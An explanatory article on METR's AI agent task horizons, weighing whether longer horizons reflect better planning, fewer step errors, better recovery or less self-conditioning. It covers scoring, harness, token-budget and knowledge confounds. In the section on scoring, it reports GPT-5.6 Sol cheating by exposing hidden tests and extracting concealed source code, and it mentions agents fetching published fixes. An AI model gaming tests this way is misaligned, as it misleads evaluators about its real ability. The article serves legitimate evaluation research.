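# Do AI agents complete longer tasks because they plan better or because they execute more reliably?

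## What a task horizon measures and what could lengthen it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. Software called the harness gives the model instructions and some tools, typically a command line and a file editor. The model writes an action, the harness runs it and adds the result to the record of the run, and the model reads the record and writes the next action. This continues until the agent submits its work or uses up its budget. In early 2023, the best agents could do software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By the spring of 2026, the best agents could do tasks that take many hours.

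At least four changes could have produced this growth in the task horizon, which doesn't distinguish between them. Agents may choose better plans. They may make fewer errors in each step, or correct more of the errors they make. They may also be less prone to a problem peculiar to language models, which are more likely to make mistakes once their context contains their own earlier mistakes.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

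A task horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics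 processor. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. This applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Next, the agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's later practice. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at human performance and discards the rest of the information. METR gives the same zero to a run that got nineteen of twenty things right and a run that went wrong in its first minute, with no record of why either one failed.

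METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the agent's chance of success. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

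Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has a β of about 0.86, using natural logarithms. On that curve, its chance of success is a little over one in three on a two-hour task and about one in seven on an eight-hour task.

An agent's reliability on tasks near its horizon varies widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a fair coin toss, GPT-5 would have failed six runs out of six on only about one task in 64. A horizon can therefore grow because an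 agent becomes dependable on tasks it sometimes solved, or because it starts to solve tasks it had always failed. A lower rate of random slips is a much more natural explanation for the first kind of growth than for the second.

### The series, and how far to trust it

In its January release of Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025) at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 320 minutes. Both values predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting. The horizon is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on May 8, 2026. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least sixteenfold, or four doublings.

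METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans that long, so one or two results at the top can move the curve a lot. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating. Mythos Preview was the last model in the series before METR changed the measurement on November 20, 2026, with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

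Even well inside the range, individual horizon estimates are imprecise. A note for METR by one of the original paper's main authors put Opus 4.5's horizon under the earlier task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

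Equal multiples of the task horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. By their estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from 60 minutes to 16 hours lies above the 2-to-30-minute range, so it still needs explaining.

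### Human minutes, working time and steps

A 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 16 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write in one attempt what a person develops by trial and error, and they need to look up less. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous fixes.

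A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had contractors and regular maintainers fix the same issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, lists a maintainer's advantages as experience with past bugs in the same package, fluency with the code, and a sense of whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's task times are closer to the contractors', so a fix listed at five hours could take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

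Naam's critique of the measure, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Estimates that extend METR's trend to current models are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Contractors' slower completion times could explain much of that gap, though probably not all of it.

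A task horizon doesn't count steps, which are single actions or state updates by the agent. Suppose an older model writes a module in twelve small edits and a newer one writes it in a single action. If both go wrong on one action in fifty, the newer model still fails less often because it takes fewer actions. Inferring errors per step from a longer horizon therefore requires a separate count of steps. The best-known simple model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), avoids the need for this count by assuming a constant risk of failure per minute of *human* time.

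### One bug, four explanations

Suppose a program of several hundred thousand lines sends out invoices, and customers in one country receive totals that are wrong by a cent. An agent has the code, a command line and the program's automated tests. An older agent fails to fix the bug, and its successor succeeds. What changed between the two agents?

The improvement could come from better planning, which here means deciding which steps to take and in what order. The older agent opens the invoice template, where the wrong figure appears, and adjusts the rounding there. The newer agent writes a small test that reproduces the wrong total, traces the error back through the tax calculation to the currency conversion, and fixes it there. The older agent may have issued every command flawlessly, but it chose the wrong place to make the fix.

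If both agents have the good plan, they can still differ in execution, which means carrying out steps already decided. The older agent might misremember a function's name or change the wrong one of two similar lines in one step out of 50, and its successor in one out of 200, a fraction called the per-step error rate.

The older agent and its successor might also make errors at the same rate but respond to them differently. Suppose both make a bad edit that causes fourteen tests to fail. The older agent runs the same command again or submits its work anyway, while the successor reads the first error message, undoes the edit and tries another. This is recovery, which means that the agent repairs its own error, without outside help, before the run ends. A fatal error is one that the agent does not repair and that makes the task fail. Better recovery makes fatal errors rarer without changing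 the per-step error rate.

Self-conditioning is the least familiar of the four. Before each action, the model reads its context, including the record of its earlier actions. Its basic training was to continue text plausibly, and another botched edit is a plausible continuation of a record full of them. So the older agent might err on one step in 50 while its record is clean but one in 10 after three mistakes, while its successor stays at one in 50. This can happen even to an agent that recovers well, because undoing an edit restores the file but leaves the bad edit and its error messages in the context.

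The boundaries between planning, execution and recovery are not perfectly sharp. Deciding what to do after the tests fail is also planning, but it counts as recovery when the agent's own error prompted the decision. The classification also depends on how detailed the plan is. "Repair the conversion function" is a single step in a plan but takes a dozen small decisions to carry out, so an evaluator who writes coarser plans will attribute more of the failures to execution.

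Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Reliability and adaptation sound like execution and recovery, while logical reasoning could serve a plan or a single step. Their evidence comes from reading failed runs by a 2023 GPT-4 model and OpenAI's o1 from 2024, so it doesn't cover any growth after o1. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the work, adds that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. That difficulty is equally consistent with poor planning and with an accumulation of small errors.

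### Written plans and internal planning

A written plan is a plan the agent states in its reasoning or in a file such as a to-do list. Internal planning is computation inside the model that represents future steps or outcomes and uses them to choose the current step. An agent can have either without the other.

A transcript may not show whether the agent predicted the effects of its changes. The agent working on the invoices might start by writing a list: reproduce the fault, trace the figure, repair the function, run the tests. Any guide to debugging contains that list, so a model that has read many such guides can write it from memory and follow it line by line without representing what this particular program will do once the function changes. Or the agent might write no plan but, while repairing the function, also change a second file that the repair would have broken. The transcript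 would look the same whether the model worked out the breakage in advance or had only learned that these two kinds of file tend to change together.

The difference between better planning and more reliable execution matters to anyone who wants to know whether training has produced search inside the model. Search here means generating several courses of action, predicting where each leads and picking one by comparing the predictions. A model can make fewer errors per step without search. Reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before answering, may complete longer tasks because they write down plans. If so, a person can inspect at least some of the weighing of options, provided that the text reflects what really determines the action. Search within the network would leave no such text. Only a gain from internal planning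 would be evidence of it, and weak evidence, because a model can also plan internally by predicting the outcome of one candidate step and taking it, without comparing alternatives.

### Why long tasks are hard at all

A list of hypotheses from 2026, which draws on experience at METR, offers five reasons why AI agents do worse on longer tasks even though they don't tire. Longer tasks are less well defined and call for more judgement or taste. A day's worth of software, for example, has to be well designed, while a ten-line function mostly just has to be correct. Longer tasks may also require narrow expertise, though the list's author doubts that models lack the knowledge for METR's own tasks. They usually take more steps, each with some chance of a random failure. They are unlike the short tasks that probably dominated the model's training, and they leave more room for errors to accumulate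 in the record of its work and cause others. Finally, they require the agent to manage time and resources. An agent with eight hours for a machine-learning experiment has to decide how much time to spend on each idea and when to drop one, and models often put more effort into an approach that is failing.

Random failures, self-conditioning and resource management match three of the four explanations, with resource management corresponding to planning. The list has no separate entry for recovery, although doubling down is partly a failure to recover. Judgement and expertise fall outside the four explanations, and expertise could lengthen a horizon by itself. An agent that has learned how the country in the invoice example rounds its sales tax may fix a bug it always failed to fix before, even if it plans the same way and slips just as often. Anyone attributing a gain to planning or execution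 first has to rule out a gain in expertise.

The list concerns what makes long tasks hard, which may differ from what has improved. Horizons could be growing because agents make fewer execution errors, even if judgement remains the largest obstacle. METR's November results are compatible with that. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

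## Checking that a longer horizon is a real gain in ability

A newer agent can have a longer measured horizon than its predecessor without planning or executing any better. The evaluators may have scored its runs differently, the gap may be noise, or the newer agent may have had better tools, more tokens or more knowledge of the field. Scoring is the sensible first check because every later figure depends on it.

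### How the evaluators scored the runs

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had, for example, packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. On another task it extracted concealed source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

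| Treatment of a cheating run | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may make the horizon too short, because the model might have completed the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do and raises the estimate to at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

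METR considers none of the three figures robust. It inferred from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is shorter than Claude Mythos Preview's, which is at least 16 hours, under the standard rule and much longer under the other two. Whether there is any gain to explain therefore depends on the scoring rule. Applying the same rule to both agents helps, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats.

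Agents can also find answers without breaking into anything. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public code. In early runs with web access, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Scoring can also be too harsh. In a February comparison of harnesses, METR (2026) found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

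### Whether the gap is larger than the noise

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves, which had penalised steep curves and so made every agent's curve a little too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's 50% horizon, so flattening its curve lengthened its estimated horizon. Most tasks are longer than a weak agent's horizon, so flattening its curve shortened the estimate. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons from old agents to new ones. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, the correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. That is small compared with a fivefold rise, but not compared with a rise of a third.

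Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The note reports that changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubles its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. An agent that stops failing easy short tasks could therefore show a shorter 50% horizon, so anyone looking for a gain in reliability should read the two horizons together.

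Errors in the human times are harder to correct. The note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which lengthens the measured horizons of the agents that can do those tasks. Correcting for this could cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though the author is very unsure of the figure. It would make little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so the error is easy to mistake for progress. METR has also acknowledged that most of its longer tasks have no human times, so systematically misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

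The largest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. If two agents each had such an interval and their errors were independent, the ratio of their horizons would be uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. METR gives both agents the same tasks, so some of the error cancels and the true uncertainty is smaller, but the intervals for the newest models are wider than a factor of two. On these numbers, the roughly fivefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to be noise. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, between two and three times, is much less certain to be real.

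### What the harness contributes

METR's February comparison kept the model fixed and changed the harness. One of METR's usual harnesses, ReAct, is a plain loop of actions and results. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before it carries out the top-rated one. METR compared these with the developers' own products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which have far more elaborate instructions, including to keep to-do lists on long tasks. It then recalculated the horizons on many random resamplings of the data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

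The to-do lists could even do harm. In one run, Opus 4.5 drew up a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and also repeated runs with the same model and harness, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating the run. No harness led consistently, though OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose answers were often cut short at the output limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with one DeepSeek model.

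On the example curve in the previous section, where β is about 0.86, raising an agent's success rate on tasks at its horizon by 14 percentage points, from 50% to 64%, would nearly double the horizon. A rise of 5 points would lengthen it by about a quarter. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ran eight models in two harnesses on accounting work and found that scores differed by an average of 1.2 points between them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a gap of up to 28 points between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on questions that require searching the web and reading files. Harnesses with a separate planning stage did best on those questions, and agents in them recovered from errors more often on the harder ones.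 However, the plain loop they beat had a different set of tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning stage may have replaced thinking that a reasoning model normally does by itself.

The harness probably matters most when a run is long enough for the agent to lose track of its work or stop too soon. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) kept the same model and the same program for carrying out its actions, but added a layer that manages the state of the task. The share of long computer-use tasks completed in full tripled, though the developers were testing their own product. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 twelve hours per task. Both often did better when the harness kept an explicit goal active, or repeatedly restarted the agent with a fresh context and a progress file. But a more elaborate product doesn't always help. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a business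 simulation, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex both did worse than in a minimal harness, and took fewer turns per simulated day.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters at least as much as the choice between comparable frontier models. Liu and Han's results and those of *APEX-Accounting* are evidence against this for shorter, well-specified work. The claim is more plausible for runs of many hours, and METR's null result doesn't settle it, because the models METR tested had horizons of only a few hours. Whether or not the claim is right, the paper's proposal to run every model in every harness is sensible, because it lets evaluators check whether the newer model leads in all of them.

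### What the token budget contributes

Most evaluations limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the clearest evidence that this limit matters. One recent model's 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that such horizons double every 4.7 months, so the extra tokens gave this model the equivalent of about a year of progress. For the best current models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, which measured GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on offensive cybersecurity tasks at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

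Tight token budgets affect horizons so strongly because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. Agents therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

By contrast, when METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the horizon barely changed. A budget distorts a comparison only if it cuts off runs that would have succeeded. The most likely explanation for the different results is that 8 million tokens was already enough for most tasks Opus 4.5 could do, whereas 2.5 million is not enough for newer models on AISI's tasks.

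Both agents need the same budget, but its size still affects the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Claude and GPT models in one harness. The newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. AISI's fitted trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for its time series because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

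If one agent outperforms another only at large token budgets, that is still a gain in ability, since both agents had the same budget. But the lead alone isn't enough to determine the cause, because the agent may use the extra tokens to plan, to check and repair its work, or just to carry out more steps.

### Whether the newer agent simply knows more

An agent that passes all these checks may still have a longer horizon because of its knowledge. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons from published benchmark scores. The leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent has to operate software as a person does. A model's general ability to plan is unlikely to differ that much between these domains.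 One computer-use benchmark's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. The estimates are rough, since many of the human times were guesses and the published scores came from different harnesses. But a gap this large suggests that familiarity with a kind of work, including the ability to perceive what is on the screen, can greatly change a horizon.

The mix of subjects in METR's own suite therefore matters. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, notes that the best models' horizons had moved through the range from one to four hours that year, and that the suite then had only 14 tasks in that range. It argues that most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, on which developers were already concentrating their training. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on these subjects,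 perhaps without intending to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. The critique suggests that this may be because most of the longer tasks were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided in training.

The critique also claimed that METR's choice of curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically, but the replies largely refuted this. A METR employee, speaking personally, fitted a different curve and still got exponential growth, and another commenter got a similar trend from a method that assumes no particular curve. The critic accepted that the curve probably didn't matter, but still thought the choice of subjects was the more serious problem. One of the METR paper's authors agreed that the number and distribution of tasks were among the measure's main limitations. Commenters also pointed to six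 years of growth and similar trends on other benchmarks, which is good evidence that horizons really are rising. It isn't evidence against the idea that knowledge is the cause, because models could have been learning more about all these fields at once.

A few tasks of one type can add hours to a model's measured horizon. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR recalculated horizons without the publicly available tasks, and most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally, so the improvement seems genuine, but it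 is concentrated in one kind of work.

An evaluator could separate knowledge from planning and execution by giving both agents the specialist facts a task requires, without saying how to use them. In the invoice example, the evaluator would give them the country's rule for rounding sales tax. If the older agent then fixes the bug, it had lacked the rule but could already plan and carry out the repair.

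### What to hold constant

When comparing an old agent with a new one:

- Apply one scoring rule to both, including for cheating and for answers found online, and check whether the gain survives under the other rules.
- Use the same tasks, human times and fitting method, refit the older agent's results if the method has changed, and put an interval on the ratio of the two horizons.
- Run both agents in the same harness with the same tools and network access, repeat the runs unchanged, and then try a second harness.
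- Give both the same token budget, at several sizes, up to the point where more tokens stop helping.
- Compare them field by field, and supply both with any specialist facts that the tasks require.

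## How small changes in error, recovery or planning multiply the horizon

When tasks take hundreds of steps, slightly fewer errors per step can double an agent's horizon, the length of task it completes. Better recovery or a shorter plan can do the same. The arithmetic is easiest when the horizon is counted in steps instead of human time.

### From step accuracy to horizon

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the basic formula from two assumptions. The agent gets every step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It also never repairs a mistake, so a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting H steps right is p^H. The horizon at a success rate s is the length at which this chance has fallen to s:

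p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln p = ln s, and therefore

H = ln s / ln p

At 50% success, s is 0.5:

| Step accuracy (p) | Errors | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 step in 100 | 69 steps |
| 0.995 | 1 step in 200 | 138 steps |
| 0.999 | 1 step in 1,000 | 693 steps |

When errors are rare, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A fixed improvement in accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon more for an agent that is already accurate. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.4% adds 46 steps, while raising it from 99.5% to 99.9% adds about 550.

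In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same compounding to argue that language models were doomed on long outputs, because any constant chance of error per token drives the chance of a fully correct answer towards zero. With a 1% error rate, 100 tokens in a row are all correct only 37% of the time. Sinha and colleagues accept the algebra but point out that it also means a small reduction in the error rate can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

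### Why exponential growth needs only shrinking gains

For an agent with 99% step accuracy to double its horizon three times, from 69 steps to about 550, its accuracy has to rise to 99.5%, then 99.75%, then 99.875%. Each doubling requires half the improvement of the one before. If the horizon starts at one step and doubles every period, the accuracy required after t periods is 2^(−1/2^t), which is 50% at the start and 99.93% after ten periods. Scores on a test made of short questions would almost stop rising while the horizon kept doubling.

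*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds a reason to expect this pattern. Error rates typically fall as a power law in training compute, which has grown exponentially. The error rate therefore falls by a constant fraction each year, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. On this account, more reliable execution could explain the trend without any improvement in planning, but that isn't evidence that it does.

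If each step does work that takes a person one minute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon implies a step accuracy of 98.85%, and Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon implies 99.93%. An improvement of about one percentage point would account for the whole sixteenfold rise. But newer agents often do more in each action, so the number of steps per human minute has changed too. A constant risk per minute is also hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, since it would give the longer tasks 15 times the risk.

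### Adding the plan and recovery

A slightly larger formula makes room for planning and recovery. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

success = q · (1 − e(1 − r))^n

Here q is the chance that the agent's plan is workable, e is the per-step error rate, r is the chance that the agent recovers from an error, and n is the number of steps. The chance of a fatal error at each step is therefore e(1 − r). Solving for n gives the horizon:

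n = ln(s/q) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

Take an agent with q = 0.9, e = 0.02 and r = 0.5. It makes an error on one step in 50, repairs half of its errors, and so makes a fatal error on one step in 100. Its 50% horizon is about 58 steps. The table changes one thing at a time and gives the length of each task in steps of the original plan, so that a more efficient plan counts as a gain:

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
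|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 12 |
| Half as many errors (e = 0.01) | 117 | 23 |
| Better recovery (r = 0.75) | 117 | 23 |
| A plan with half as many steps | 117 | 23 |
| Every plan workable (q = 1) | 69 | 22 |

The values of q and e are invented, but r = 0.5 has some support. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%. The recovery rate ranged from 33% for a GPT-5 agent on web tasks to 66% for the best of three desktop agents. Changing only r from 0.33 to 0.66 in the formula raises the 50% horizon from about 44 steps to 86. The formula treats every unrepaired error as fatal, but some of the errors the paper counted as unrepaired may have done little harm, so the actual horizons could be longer.

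Better recovery has the same increasing returns as better accuracy. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the fatal errors, as does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. The effects of accuracy, recovery and planning also multiply. An agent that makes 30% fewer errors, leaves a 30% smaller share of them unrepaired and needs 30% fewer steps has a horizon almost three times as long. No single factor explains that gain, since each contributes a factor of about 1.4.

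A shorter plan doesn't help if its steps become proportionally riskier, for example if each does twice as much but goes wrong twice as often. Planning can also lower the error rate directly if the agent chooses steps that are easy to carry out or undo. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in real agent tasks the plan can change both the number of actions and the accuracy of each one.

### What the 80% horizon can and cannot distinguish

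A rise in the 50% horizon from 58 steps to 117 fits three of the changes in the table equally well. The agent may make fewer errors, repair a larger share of them, or use a plan with half as many steps. The 80% horizon doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it doubles in all three cases. Two agents could also have identical horizons even if one makes more errors, provided it repairs a larger share of them.

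The 80% horizon does distinguish these changes from a higher q. Raising q from 0.9 to 1, so that every plan is workable, lengthens the 50% horizon by less than a fifth but nearly doubles the 80% horizon. An 80% success rate allows the agent to fail 20% of the time, and unworkable plans account for half of those failures when q is 0.9, so removing them matters most on short tasks. If q were below 0.8, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however reliably it carried out its plans.

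Raising q has little effect on the 50% horizon only when q is already high. With q = 0.6, the 50% horizon would be only 18 steps, and raising q to 0.9 would more than triple it. But q can't exceed 1, whereas the fatal-error rate can keep halving. For q alone to raise the horizon sixteenfold, the older agent's plans would have to have been workable just 52% of the time. Several doublings are therefore much easier to explain by fewer fatal errors or more efficient plans than by a higher q.

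That argument assumes that an agent plans once, at the start, and is equally likely to plan successfully on tasks of any length. On a long task it probably has to make many planning decisions. Suppose it makes one every 20 steps and gets 90% of them right, with the same 1% chance of a fatal error at each step. Its 50% horizon is then 45 steps, rising to 55 if it gets 95% of the decisions right. The 80% horizon rises by the same proportion. Because bad decisions now compound just as slips do, we can't tell from the two horizons whether the agent is making fewer bad decisions or fewer slips.

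The result also depends on how many important decisions a longer task adds. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the risk in a long text lies in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and that their number grows more slowly than the text. If the same is true of agents, success falls much more slowly with task length than it would if every step were equally risky. Suppose a 500-step task has ten key decisions, each with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, and each remaining step has a 0.01% chance. The agent succeeds 57% of the time. If a 1,000-step task still has only ten key decisions, success falls to 54%. If every step instead carried the 500-step task's average risk, success would fall from 58% to 33%.

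Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis of other work. They fitted no curves, and their evidence is about tokens, not an agent's actions. But the example shows that an agent could greatly extend its horizon by making a few better decisions, even if its ordinary steps became no more reliable.

We can't measure q from METR's data on real horizons either. The 50% horizon in that data is four to six times the 80% horizon, and the formula gives ratios in that range when q is between 0.88 and 0.94. With q = 1 the ratio would be only 3.1. But a mix of easy and hard tasks would also raise the ratio, as would a risk of failure that declines as the task goes on, which statisticians describe with Weibull curves.

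### When one error makes the next more likely

These calculations all assume a constant error rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Self-conditioning could explain this drop, but later steps may also be harder, and a longer context can reduce accuracy even when it contains no errors.

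Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) provides more specific evidence from 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. Lee defined a task's usual tools as those that appear in more than half of the successful runs. After an agent called a tool outside this set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, against a baseline of 18.1%. The comparison is within runs, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between good and bad runs. However, an unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent that takes a sensible detour may make several in a row. Sinha and colleagues' experiments, which plant errors in a model's record, test self-conditioning more directly.

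To add self-conditioning to the illustration, keep q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, and let the agent err on one step in 50 while its record is clean. After its first error it errs on one step in ten for the rest of the run, even if it repaired that first error. The chance of success after n steps is the sum of two cases, a run with no errors and a run with at least one error but no fatal one:

success = 0.9 · [0.98^n + (0.98^n − 0.95^n)/3]

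The first term is the chance of no error in n steps. The second is the chance that a first error occurs and is repaired, and that no fatal error follows when each later step has a 5% chance of one, summed over every step where the first error could occur. Self-conditioning cuts the 50% horizon by nearly a third, from 58 steps to about 40, but the 80% horizon only from 12 to 10, because most short runs end before the first error. Eliminating it would therefore lengthen the 50% horizon proportionally more than the 80% horizon, whereas raising q lengthens the 80% horizon proportionally more.

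With self-conditioning, fewer errors and better recovery also no longer lengthen the horizon equally. Halving both error rates, to one step in 100 and one in 20, still roughly doubles the 50% horizon, from 40 steps to 79. Raising the recovery rate r to 0.75 instead extends it to only 57, because even a repaired error stays in the record and makes later errors more likely.

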